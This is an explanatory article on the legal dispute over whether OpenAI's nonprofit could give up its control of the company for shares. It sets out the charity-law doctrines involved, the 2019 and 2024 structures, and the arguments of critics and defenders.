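# The argument that OpenAI's nonprofit cannot sell its control over AGI development

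## OpenAI's nonprofit, its legal purpose and the plan to end its control

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. That charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), still controls the business, and its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

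In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit shares in the business. Scholars of nonprofit law, former employees and others replied that no payment could make up for the loss, since control of the company was the nonprofit's main means of serving its purpose. OpenAI argued that the shares would make the nonprofit one of the best funded in history and better able to serve the same mission. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025, and the nonprofit kept control in an altered form. The legal question remains because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about a later restructuring, leaves the nonprofit's board to decide whether to give up its controlling shares one day.

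### The purpose clause

Organizers create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. For a charity, the most important sentence in the certificate is the purpose clause, which fixes what the charity must use its assets for. OpenAI's nonprofit filed its current clause on 23 April 2020, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI staff. Under the clause, the nonprofit exists to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and one way it may do this is by "conducting and/or funding" AI research. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, quoted the text in a 2025 article for ProMarket and noted that the certificate also lets the nonprofit support safe development and distribution of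 the technology, and related education and policy research.

This wording can be read in two ways. The word "ensure" seems to require the nonprofit to influence how companies build AGI, while "and/or funding" leaves room for a charity that gives money away and builds nothing. Neither reading makes being first to build AGI part of the purpose. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI directly, but also to considering its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same result.

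The original purpose clause, in the certificate of 8 December 2015, was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". OpenAI attached that certificate to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. There was no reference to AGI in the certificate, and OpenAI undertook to seek to open-source the technology "when applicable". The 2020 text has a looser commitment to distribute the technology for the public benefit. Some legal commentary from 2024 and 2025 still quotes the 2015 wording.

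Under its original 2015 certificate, the nonprofit is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. No part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit dissolves, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose.

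### Who guards a charity's assets

Unlike a business corporation, whose shareholders elect its directors and can sue them, a charity has no owners. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation gives it no capital stock and no members, although the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 treat the directors in office as members and give them a vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. The same directors would therefore negotiate such a sale and vote on it, so any independent check has to come from outside the board.

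*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that directors of a charity owe duties of care and loyalty, as directors of a business do, but owe them to the charity's purposes. Delaware's Supreme Court went a little further in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), holding that those who controlled a charitable foundation had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets" because its charitable purpose was limited. The two sides of the OpenAI dispute disagree about how far a good price can satisfy that duty.

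The duty exists to benefit the public, but members of the public ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it. State attorneys general enforce it instead. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it incorporated there, and California's does because it operates and holds assets there. California's supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do either. The two roles overlap. Delaware law defines the directors' duties, and the California Attorney General relied on that standard in the 2025 agreement while claiming primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in California.

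Lawyers in this dispute often refer to OpenAI's "charitable trust", although OpenAI, Inc. is a corporation. In a charitable trust, a donor transfers property to a trustee, who holds legal title and must use the property for the charitable purpose the donor named. A charitable corporation is a legal person that owns its property itself and is directed by a board. Trustees traditionally face stricter rules than corporate directors on dealings in which they have a personal interest, and directors have more latitude in running the organization.

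Courts apply similar rules to charitable trusts and charitable corporations, though, when deciding how their assets may be used. In both, people gave money for a stated purpose, and the public meant to benefit has no practical way to enforce it. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a case about a corporation, California's Supreme Court held that charitable contributions may go only to the purposes "for which they were received in trust". *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) says Delaware case law likewise treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes.

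### Changing a purpose and selling an asset

A charity that wants to put existing assets to a different purpose has to ask a court, with the attorney general as a party to the case. The court applies the doctrine of cy pres, from a Law French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible". According to Chan Loui, the court may redirect the assets only if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful to carry out, and only to a purpose that reasonably approximates the old one. Whether the 2024 proposal triggered this test was in dispute, because OpenAI's position, as Chan Loui understood it, was that the nonprofit would change its activities but keep its purpose.

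Charities commonly sell assets such as buildings, shares and whole businesses. The usual test of such a sale is fair market value, the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree. This test protects the charity's wealth, because a sale below that price would give part of it to a private buyer.

Applying the test to a stake in a company requires separating economic rights from control rights. Economic rights are claims on the company's profits or on the proceeds if someone buys it. Control rights are powers to decide what the company does, such as choosing its directors or stopping a product release. An ordinary share carries some of each, and buyers usually pay a control premium for a block of shares large enough to control the company's decisions. OpenAI separated the two kinds of rights in 2019, when it gave outside investors economic rights and kept control with the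 nonprofit.

### The 2019 structure

By its own later count, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash donations while it was purely a charity; Not for Private Gain gives the figure as $130.5 million. By 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than they expected donors to give. On 11 March that year OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company.

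The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a chain of entities. It owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner. Investors and employees joined as limited partners, with a claim on profits but no say in management. OpenAI later added another subsidiary, in which Microsoft took a minority stake, and the same management company ran that one too. The nonprofit's board thus directed the business itself. *Not for Private Gain*'s follow-up letter called this "comprehensive management control" and contrasted it with the weaker position of a controlling shareholder.

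The company's operating agreement provided that its duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The company also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and it could reinvest all its cash and never pay a distribution. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, as it did in November 2023, though he returned within days.

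The profit cap limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The round raised somewhat more than $100 million, so its investors could collect at most a little over $10 billion in total. Fortune (2019) named Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman among them. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI worth far more than any existing company, when most of the money would go to the nonprofit. It would not limit investors' returns if OpenAI did merely well.

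Technology had its own rule. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, listed the nonprofit's control, the profit cap and the board's independent majority as provisions that kept OpenAI on its mission, and added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The rule had teeth in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's technology would end at that point, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. (The software developer Simon Willison concluded that this clause was dead once the two companies revised their terms in April 2026.)

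OpenAI could have chosen an existing legal form in 2019, such as the public benefit corporation. Asked why it had not, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now its president, replied that OpenAI needed to write custom rules that created a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and gave the nonprofit full control.

### The 2024 plan

Five years later OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, or PBC, the form it had passed over. The PBC would have ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) argued in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had already made their money conditional on a simpler structure.

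A PBC is a for-profit company. Delaware law requires its directors, unlike a charity's, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The law does not rank the three, and courts defer heavily to the directors' choice of balance so long as they act with care and without conflicts of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders can sue over that balance, though with difficulty, and that the intended beneficiaries cannot. The same mission statement would therefore have bound OpenAI's management less tightly in a PBC's certificate than it did in the 2019 contracts.

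The nonprofit would have given up its control of the business. OpenAI announced that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit's existing interest in the company would have become PBC shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI did not give a number of shares or a dollar figure, and it did not price control separately. In a later court filing, it described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's current economic interest for equity in the PBC.

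With that wealth the nonprofit would have hired its own managers and staff and turned to charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The scale would have been much larger than that of its past grants, which came to about $10.3 million in its 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023, according to the tax filings that Not for Private Gain cites. OpenAI presented the change as a gain for the nonprofit, writing that the existing structure did not allow the nonprofit to "easily do more than control the for-profit".

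The announcement left several of the 2019 safeguards unmentioned. The comparison below combines OpenAI's own description with the open letter's reading of those gaps.

| | 2019 structure | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board |
| Place of profit | Below the mission, by contract | In balance with the mission |
| Who can enforce the duty to the mission | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's directors | PBC shareholders |
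| Returns above the profit cap | To the nonprofit | No public terms; press reports pointed to an end of the cap |
| Control of AGI | The nonprofit | No public terms; by default the PBC |
| Charter pledge to stop competing with, and help, a safety-minded rival close to AGI | In force | No public terms |
| The nonprofit's main work | Governing the company | Health care, education and science |

### Timeline to December 2026

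- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI published the 2024 plan.
- **5 May 2025:** After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that the business would still become a PBC.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completed a revised restructuring. As OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC and kept the power to appoint and replace the PBC's directors.
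- **May 2026:** A jury rejected the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had brought over OpenAI's shift away from its original form, as reported by Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.
- **1 December 2026:** *The New York Times* reported that the nonprofit had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The valuation, as of the end of 2025, comprised about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

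## The case that no price can replace control

Some critics of the 2024 plan wanted to make sure the nonprofit got enough shares, while others objected to exchanging control for shares at all. They argued that the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and that no number of shares would let it do that as well as running one of the companies most likely to build AGI.

Two days after OpenAI announced the plan, Encode (2024), an AI policy advocacy group, backed Elon Musk's request for a court order against the restructuring and argued that no price could make up for losing control over how AGI transforms society. The fullest statement of this position is the April 2025 open letter from Not for Private Gain. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, its main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi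 of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, who runs a legal advocacy group. The signers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher, and Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists.

### The argument step by step

Drawn together from the letter and from the work of nonprofit-law scholars, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The nonprofit has a specific purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
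2. The directors may use the nonprofit's assets only for that purpose, even if another charitable use would do a great deal of good.
3. Control of a leading AGI developer is the nonprofit's chief means of serving the purpose.
4. No sum that a buyer might pay would now get the nonprofit comparable influence over AGI.
5. The directors would therefore breach their duty by selling control, even at full market value.

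A charity with a general purpose has much more freedom than one with a specific purpose. Chan Loui accepted that a charity set up to do good in general could plausibly defend such a plan as a change in its activities rather than its purpose. She thought this defense failed for OpenAI because its purpose clause concerns one technology.

She also believed that OpenAI had narrowed the clause deliberately. In *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of their podcast on capitalism, she told Zingales and McLean (2025) that she had asked someone why the 2020 text was so much more specific than the 2015 one. The person replied that people had taken risks with the technology, and OpenAI wanted to fix the purpose in writing. This account is second-hand, and Chan Loui did not name the person, but it fits the timing, since OpenAI filed the new clause about a year after it first took investors' money.

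On this view, building AGI is not itself the nonprofit's purpose. The letter's signers quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure it goes well for the world. If that is right, the directors cannot justify a sale just by showing that it would help OpenAI build AGI sooner.

Under the *Holt* rule, a charity's assets must serve its own purpose, so most of the benefits OpenAI advertised do not count in favor of the sale. The signers did not deny that a rich foundation for health care, education and science could do good, but they replied that it would not be doing what the nonprofit's certificate requires. They compared OpenAI's nonprofit to a hypothetical one whose mission is to ensure that nuclear technology develops safely and for everyone's benefit. In 1943 this nonprofit controls the Manhattan Project, the American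 program to build an atomic bomb, and sells that control to a for-profit company so that it can pursue other charitable work.

The comparison is effective, but it combines two objections, that the imaginary nonprofit gives up control of a dangerous technology and that it stops working on the problem. A nonprofit that sold the project and spent all the proceeds on nuclear safety would be a harder case. The Manhattan Project was also the only American bomb program, whereas OpenAI in 2025 was one of several companies trying to build AGI, so a buyer would not have acquired control of the whole technology.

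The critics could cite OpenAI's Charter to support the premise that control is the nonprofit's chief means of pursuing its mission. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A foundation without control of a developer would have little left except advocacy and grants. With control, the directors could put safety ahead of profit and decide what to do with AGI itself. The signers suggested that they might subsidize access to it or hand it to a public body. Twelve former employees argued in an April 2025 court brief, reported on by The Decoder, that a nonprofit with only a shareholder's role could not enforce the Charter, including its pledge to help a safety-minded rival.

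Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago who also signed the letter, argued from the investors' behavior. He said in the podcast that a profit cap of 100 times was hardly a tight limit, so he asked why new investors would insist on ending the nonprofit's control. He could think of only one way that control would reduce their returns, which was if the most profitable course was bad for humanity. That is also when the public most needs the nonprofit in charge. Chan Loui agreed. But the inference overlooks other possible motives. Investors may dislike control by a board that can dismiss a chief executive without warning, as this one did in 2023, or they may prefer a structure they know, which is the reason OpenAI gave in court. Zingales's argument still shows that a buyer of control would get the right to decide cases where profit and mission conflict.

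OpenAI came close to admitting this when it announced the plan and complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signers answered that the board could already consider investors' interests when this helped the mission, but could not favor investors at the mission's expense. They concluded that OpenAI wanted to lift that restriction.

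The remaining premise is that money could not buy the same influence back. In a late 2024 interview with Chan Loui, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that a board with control can hire its own staff, insist on being in the room for major decisions, and direct them. If it had money instead, it could make grants, but he said foundations that have tried to influence AI this way have found it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit's importance lay in its place inside the company. "It's not a numerical amount," she said. "It's a position that is rare." In the later podcast she also cited Altman's own prediction that money might not matter much after AGI as a reason to doubt the value of payment.

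Wiblin also explained why an offer of full market value would not settle whether to sell. The nonprofit should get at least what other buyers would pay, and at least enough to make up for the damage to its mission. Economists call the lowest amount a seller should accept a reservation price. For most assets that a charity sells, such as a spare building, the reservation price is below the market price, so the charity only needs to get the market price. The critics claim that the reservation price for control of OpenAI is higher than anything a buyer would offer, so the directors should keep control.

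### What OpenAI's leaders said about control

Much of the evidence that control mattered came from OpenAI. Not for Private Gain's signers collected statements by its leaders over eight years, including these:

| Year | Speaker and setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, email to Musk | A new AI project could make the technology belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit" |
| 2017 | Altman, public conversation | OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders |
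| 2018 | Altman, interview | The Charter covered things OpenAI would refuse to do however much money they made |
| 2019 | OpenAI, launch of the for-profit | Investors and employees agreed that the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake |
| 2021 | Altman, interview | The incentive for unlimited profit made OpenAI "very nervous" |
| 2022 | Altman, podcast | In 2019 OpenAI wanted to keep as much of the nonprofit approach as it could, and perhaps above all its safety features |
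| 2023 | Altman, Senate testimony | OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures" that it stays focused on its mission |

The Senate testimony is the most awkward of these for OpenAI. When Altman testified, OpenAI had already taken billions of dollars from Microsoft under the structure he described. He said that each director had to act for the mission, that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that Microsoft had no board seat and no control. He also said the structure let OpenAI put safe development first while helping it secure the capital it needed. A year and a half later, OpenAI gave its need for capital as the reason to end nonprofit control. The signers asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed.

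These statements support the public argument more than the legal one. According to the letter's notes, Delaware courts apply the plain meaning of a certificate of incorporation and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts are somewhat more willing to consider it. In Delaware, an executive's interview remarks therefore count only if a judge first finds the purpose clause ambiguous. Leaders can also honestly change their minds, and in the 2022 podcast Altman was explaining one such change, the 2019 decision to take investors' money.

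Some of the best-known remarks are about wealth more than control. Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that life from Earth could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it. Giving the nonprofit a large enough share of the profits would address that worry even if it had no control. The 2017 and 2018 remarks support the critics more directly because they concern who makes the decisions and what the company would refuse to do.

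### Control as part of the purpose

Critics mean different things when they say that control has no price. In a strict version of the argument, control is part of the nonprofit's purpose, so the directors cannot sell it while the nonprofit can still pursue that purpose. In a comparative version, control is a means to the purpose, and the directors should refuse to sell because nothing on offer would serve the purpose as well.

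Chan Loui came closest to the strict version in her ProMarket article. She wrote that the plan would abandon the nonprofit's purpose because "its primary purpose was to control how OpenAI did its AI development work". Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, was blunter in a statement issued with the open letter and quoted by Obsolete. He wrote that OpenAI might one day build technology that could kill everyone, and that the nonprofit's duty to humanity "precludes giving up that control".

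If they are right, the directors cannot fix the problem by negotiating harder. They would first have to persuade a court to change the nonprofit's purpose under the cy pres doctrine. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz examined the doctrine's four grounds for such a change in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. Courts call a purpose wasteful when a charity has more assets than the purpose needs, but OpenAI complained that it had too little. The fourth ground is impracticability, which courts rarely apply and have never defined well. Horwitz and Chan Loui doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit control would qualify, because the nonprofit's purpose is to protect humanity rather than to win a race.

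In their view, even a finding of impracticability would not have been enough to justify the 2024 plan. The court would still have had to choose a new purpose as close as possible to the old one, and they saw little connection between AGI and the grants OpenAI had in mind.

The difficulty for the strict version is the text of the purpose clause, which does not mention control or a subsidiary. Chan Loui's evidence is largely about what the nonprofit does. She called overseeing the company's development of AGI its "primary activity", and OpenAI's whole defense was that a charity may change its activities. The strict version therefore needs this activity to be inseparable from the purpose. The history gives it some support, since OpenAI wrote the current clause when the nonprofit already controlled a business. The Charter points the other way, because its pledge to help a rival implies that the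 nonprofit could sometimes serve its purpose through a company it did not control. (OpenAI's defenders read the clause more broadly still.)

The strict version also requires that the purpose remain achievable under nonprofit control. In her interview with Wiblin, Chan Loui outlined the case the board would have to make that it was not. If investors refused to put in more money until the nonprofit gave up control, OpenAI might fall behind or fail, and a nonprofit in charge of a failed company could do little for anyone. Wiblin doubted this, since other investors might accept the existing terms.

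### Control as the best available means

Most of the critics' reasoning about money, including the letter's section on price, belongs to the comparative version. In that section, the signers accepted that the nonprofit could in principle use money to gain influence over AGI, but objected that it could no longer obtain as much as it already had. Elsewhere they used stricter language, calling the removal of control ultra vires, or beyond the nonprofit's legal powers. They took that term from *Oberly v. Kirby*, where Delaware's Supreme Court applied it to actions that threaten a charity's goals or assets. A sale would thus be beyond the nonprofit's powers because it harmed the mission, so the argument still depends on a comparison.

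Encode's claim that no price could be adequate is also a comparison, in which control is worth more than any possible payment. Chan Loui made the same kind of comparison in the interview with Wiblin. She called control irreplaceable, but thought the directors might reasonably conclude that they could no longer exercise it and should take a combination of cash and shares. Wiblin was not certain that the nonprofit should refuse to sell.

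The comparative version depends less on the purpose clause and more on the facts. OpenAI has to remain one of the leading developers, since control of a company that had fallen behind would do little for the mission. The money offered has to be a poor substitute for control, and the nonprofit must have no better use for the proceeds. Lovely, in his otherwise sympathetic report on the letter for Obsolete, suggested an exception to this last condition. OpenAI is only one company, and if it slowed down for safety's sake, others could overtake it. A truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding national and international limits on AI might therefore do more good than one that controlled OpenAI. He admitted that this sounded far-fetched. Still, someone who holds the comparative version has to take such an offer seriously, while someone who holds the strict version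 does not.

The argument also depends on control working in practice, because the nonprofit would lose little by selling control that had done little. Some of the critics had themselves cast doubt on this. Todor Markov, a former employee, told Lovely that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control of the for-profit. Yet in a court declaration quoted in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, he described the Charter as a "smokescreen" that had provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, called the directors' duty to humanity a "fig-leaf legal obligation", though he noted that even this made investors nervous.

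The signers of the open letter anticipated this objection. They listed failures that occurred under nonprofit control, including reports of rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team, and harsh non-disparagement agreements for departing staff. They argued that the structure gave the public an enforceable commitment, and that the remedy for a breach was to enforce it. This is a fair legal answer, because a right can be valuable before anyone uses it. But it makes the value of control depend on whether directors or attorneys general will act.

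The signers used the same list against the argument that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI first. That argument requires a reason to prefer OpenAI to its competitors, and they did not think its conduct gave one. OpenAI differed from its competitors in having a nonprofit parent with a duty to the public, and the plan would have removed that parent to help OpenAI win. The signers gave a similar answer to the worry that a Chinese company might reach AGI first. OpenAI was not the only American developer, and as a charity it could offer its staff, computing power and technology to another American company or to the government.

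This case does not depend on the belief that only a charity can build AGI safely. The signers wrote in a note that they did not think it "impossible in principle for a commercial enterprise to build AGI responsibly". They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had benefited from its charitable status, and now wanted to drop that standard under the kind of commercial pressure its structure was meant to withstand. The concession does not affect the strict version of the argument, which rests on what OpenAI promised, but it weakens the comparative version. If a company answerable to its shareholders might also act responsibly, the harm from a sale is only the difference between how the two kinds of owner would behave, which could be large where safety is expensive and small otherwise.

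### The separate complaint that the nonprofit would be underpaid

Many opponents of the restructuring made the simpler complaint that the nonprofit would get too little. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, wrote to the two attorneys general that the charity must be "fairly compensated" for losing control over "the most transformative technology of our time", as Fortune (2025) reported. Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025 more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general to ensure that the charity was adequately compensated. The consumer group Public Citizen had asked him to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit was still serving its purpose and, if appropriate, to seek its dissolution and move its assets to other charitable work.

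A high enough payment would answer this complaint, which assumes that a charity may sell what it owns. Horwitz told Fortune that nobody can buy a nonprofit itself but that it can sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have done. On that view, control is one more asset to value. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that OpenAI would be worth significantly more to investors without the charity's control. That is a good reason for the nonprofit to ask a high price, but not a reason to refuse every price, because it measures what control is worth to buyers, not to the mission.

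Several critics argued both that no price could replace control and that the nonprofit might be underpaid for it. The open letter warned that the nonprofit might receive nothing for control, because the valuable shares OpenAI promised would only have replaced the nonprofit's existing economic interest. The signers used this mainly to question the board's reasoning, since OpenAI had not explained how any sum would help the nonprofit achieve its mission.

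Horwitz and Chan Loui went further and set terms. In the Bloomberg Law article, after arguing that OpenAI had no legal ground for abandoning its purpose, they wrote that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if certain conditions were met:

- It should receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for lost control and a share in the value OpenAI expected to create, with enough ready money to operate.
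- More than half of its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work should include monitoring AI companies, OpenAI among them, and reporting on what they do.

This is not a contradiction, since lawyers often argue that a client should not sell and then, in case the client sells anyway, that the price should be high. But a critic who names acceptable terms has given up the strict version of the argument, and Chan Loui seems to have done so knowingly. When Zingales told her in the podcast that a charity's directors should not care about money at all, she called this "the purest point of view" and went on to discuss compromises.

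One compromise she suggested would reverse the 2024 plan: the nonprofit could accept a minority stake with outsized voting rights over safety, so that it could stop a dangerous development. It might even tell OpenAI that it did not need much money, as long as it kept the power to intervene. She called this her ideal but did not know whether OpenAI would agree.

The signers of the open letter did not propose terms of sale. They asked the attorneys general to block the planned restructuring, keep the nonprofit in control, and remove any director who had compromised the board's decision. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, and enough information from management to know when the company was departing from its mission.

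## The case that cash or shares can satisfy the charity's duty

OpenAI gave almost no legal argument when it announced the 2024 plan, so a defense of it has to draw on that announcement, OpenAI's later letters and scholars who were writing about other questions. One defense is that selling control would change the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. Another is that the law lets the directors choose how to pursue that purpose. Public Citizen, a persistent critic of OpenAI, argued separately that the nonprofit's control had already stopped working, so the public should take the value of that control in money.

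### A new activity under the old purpose

Chan Loui understood OpenAI to be claiming that the plan changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. A board can usually change a nonprofit's activities by a vote, without going to court.

For many charities this would be a sound argument. A charity whose certificate commits it to relieving poverty might run a bakery that trains unemployed people. If the board sells the bakery and spends the money on job-training grants, the charity is still relieving poverty, because its purpose is broad enough to be pursued in many ways.

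OpenAI's purpose clause is narrower than that, but its wording helps the argument. It mentions funding AI research but not control. A foundation also wouldn't need to own a company to pay for the education and policy research that the certificate allows. In the Charter, OpenAI counted its mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", so the nonprofit could succeed even if another organization built AGI.

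The nonprofit has also changed its activities before. It began by running a laboratory, then in 2019 handed that work to a for-profit subsidiary and began supervising it. The board made this change itself and reported it to California's attorney general, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 2025 letter from its lawyers to the attorney general. In the December 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote of that period that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". If running a laboratory and supervising a company both served one purpose, a defender of the plan can ask why making grants should not serve it too.

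The broadest reading of the charity's purpose depends on the word "benefits". It takes the purpose to cover spreading AI's benefits as well as preventing its harms, so a grant that brought AI tools to a clinic or a school would serve it directly. On 5 May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, it included a letter to employees from Altman. He described people's everyday use of ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfillments of the mission he could imagine, and he wanted the nonprofit to concentrate on using AI to get the best outcomes for people.

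Chan Loui, who thought the nonprofit's purpose was too specific for this defense to work, drew the opposite conclusion from the Charter. She took OpenAI's pledge to help a rival that was doing better as further evidence that the nonprofit's job was to oversee how AGI gets built. Her reading makes practical sense, because a foundation with only a minority of the shares could not commit OpenAI's staff and computers to helping a rival.

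The wording also causes trouble for the 2024 plan, whose grants for health care, education and science are not grants for AI research. These grants don't fit the Charter's phrase about aiding others either, because "this outcome" means safe and beneficial AGI, and a grant to a hospital does not help anyone build that. Not for Private Gain's *November update*, which later compared the plan with the final outcome, described the separate nonprofit that OpenAI had first proposed as having "no explicit connection to AI safety or security".

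These replies work well against the plan that OpenAI announced, but OpenAI could have answered them by changing a few sentences. It could have restricted the new foundation to AI safety research, public access to AI and protection against AI's dangers, all of which fit the certificate. It has since moved in that direction. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and that OpenAI would make significant use of the nonprofit's resources to protect society against new risks, such as pathogens that people design with AI. (The same statement does not repeat the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it.)

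With grants of that kind, the broad reading would refute the strict claim that control is part of the purpose. The comparative claim, that grants serve the purpose less well than control does, could still be true. The disagreement would then be about who has the right to make that comparison.

### The directors' choice of means

Directors decide how to pursue a charity's purpose, and courts are reluctant to override them. Whether to sell an asset at a fair price is ordinarily one of those decisions. On this argument, directors could give up control if they honestly concluded that a very large endowment would do more for the purpose than keeping control would, even if outsiders thought them wrong.

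Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, explained the reasons for such deference in a 2024 ProMarket article about Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI. He distinguished two doctrines that sound alike:

- **Private inurement** occurs when people with influence over a charity, such as its chief executive, use that influence to enrich themselves improperly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can impose heavy penalties on the insider and on directors who knowingly approved the benefit.
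- **Private benefit** occurs when the excessive gain goes to an outsider, such as an investor, and the charity's board is independent. The IRS can withdraw the charity's tax exemption, but only if the gain is substantial, and it has no milder penalty.

The law is stricter about insiders because it assumes that directors with no money at stake will usually make reasonable decisions about the mission. Leff applied this assumption to Musk's complaint that OpenAI had stopped making its technology open source. Leff wrote that if Musk had wanted to bind the directors on that point, the founding documents should have contained a clear restriction. Without one, the law properly sides with the independent directors. A defender of the 2024 plan could make the same argument about control, since the purpose clause does not require the directors to keep it.

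Leff did not take that step. His article appeared before OpenAI announced the plan, and he did not discuss a sale. He also defended nonprofit control, writing that a structure with disinterested directors in charge of the final decisions is "the best chance we have for true social enterprises".

The deference Leff described also depends on the charity having sufficient control. In the 1990s many nonprofit hospitals formed joint ventures with for-profit chains, and after several rounds of litigation the IRS accepted a control test for these ventures. The IRS presumes that a venture serves the charity's purposes if the charity has sufficient control, and presumes the opposite if the for-profit partner has too much. Leff said this test was why OpenAI's lawyers had put the independent directors unambiguously in charge of the business. The test concerns tax exemption and does not stop a charity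 from selling its interest in a venture. But directors who relied on Leff's principle to sell control would be giving up the reason they had received deference.

### What an endowment could add

OpenAI's practical case for the exchange was that wealth would let the nonprofit do more. In December 2024 it promised to "multiply the resources that our donors gave manyfold". The nonprofit's stake from the 2025 recapitalization was worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), a statement by the chair of OpenAI's board. That is more than 900 times the $137 million that donors had given in cash.

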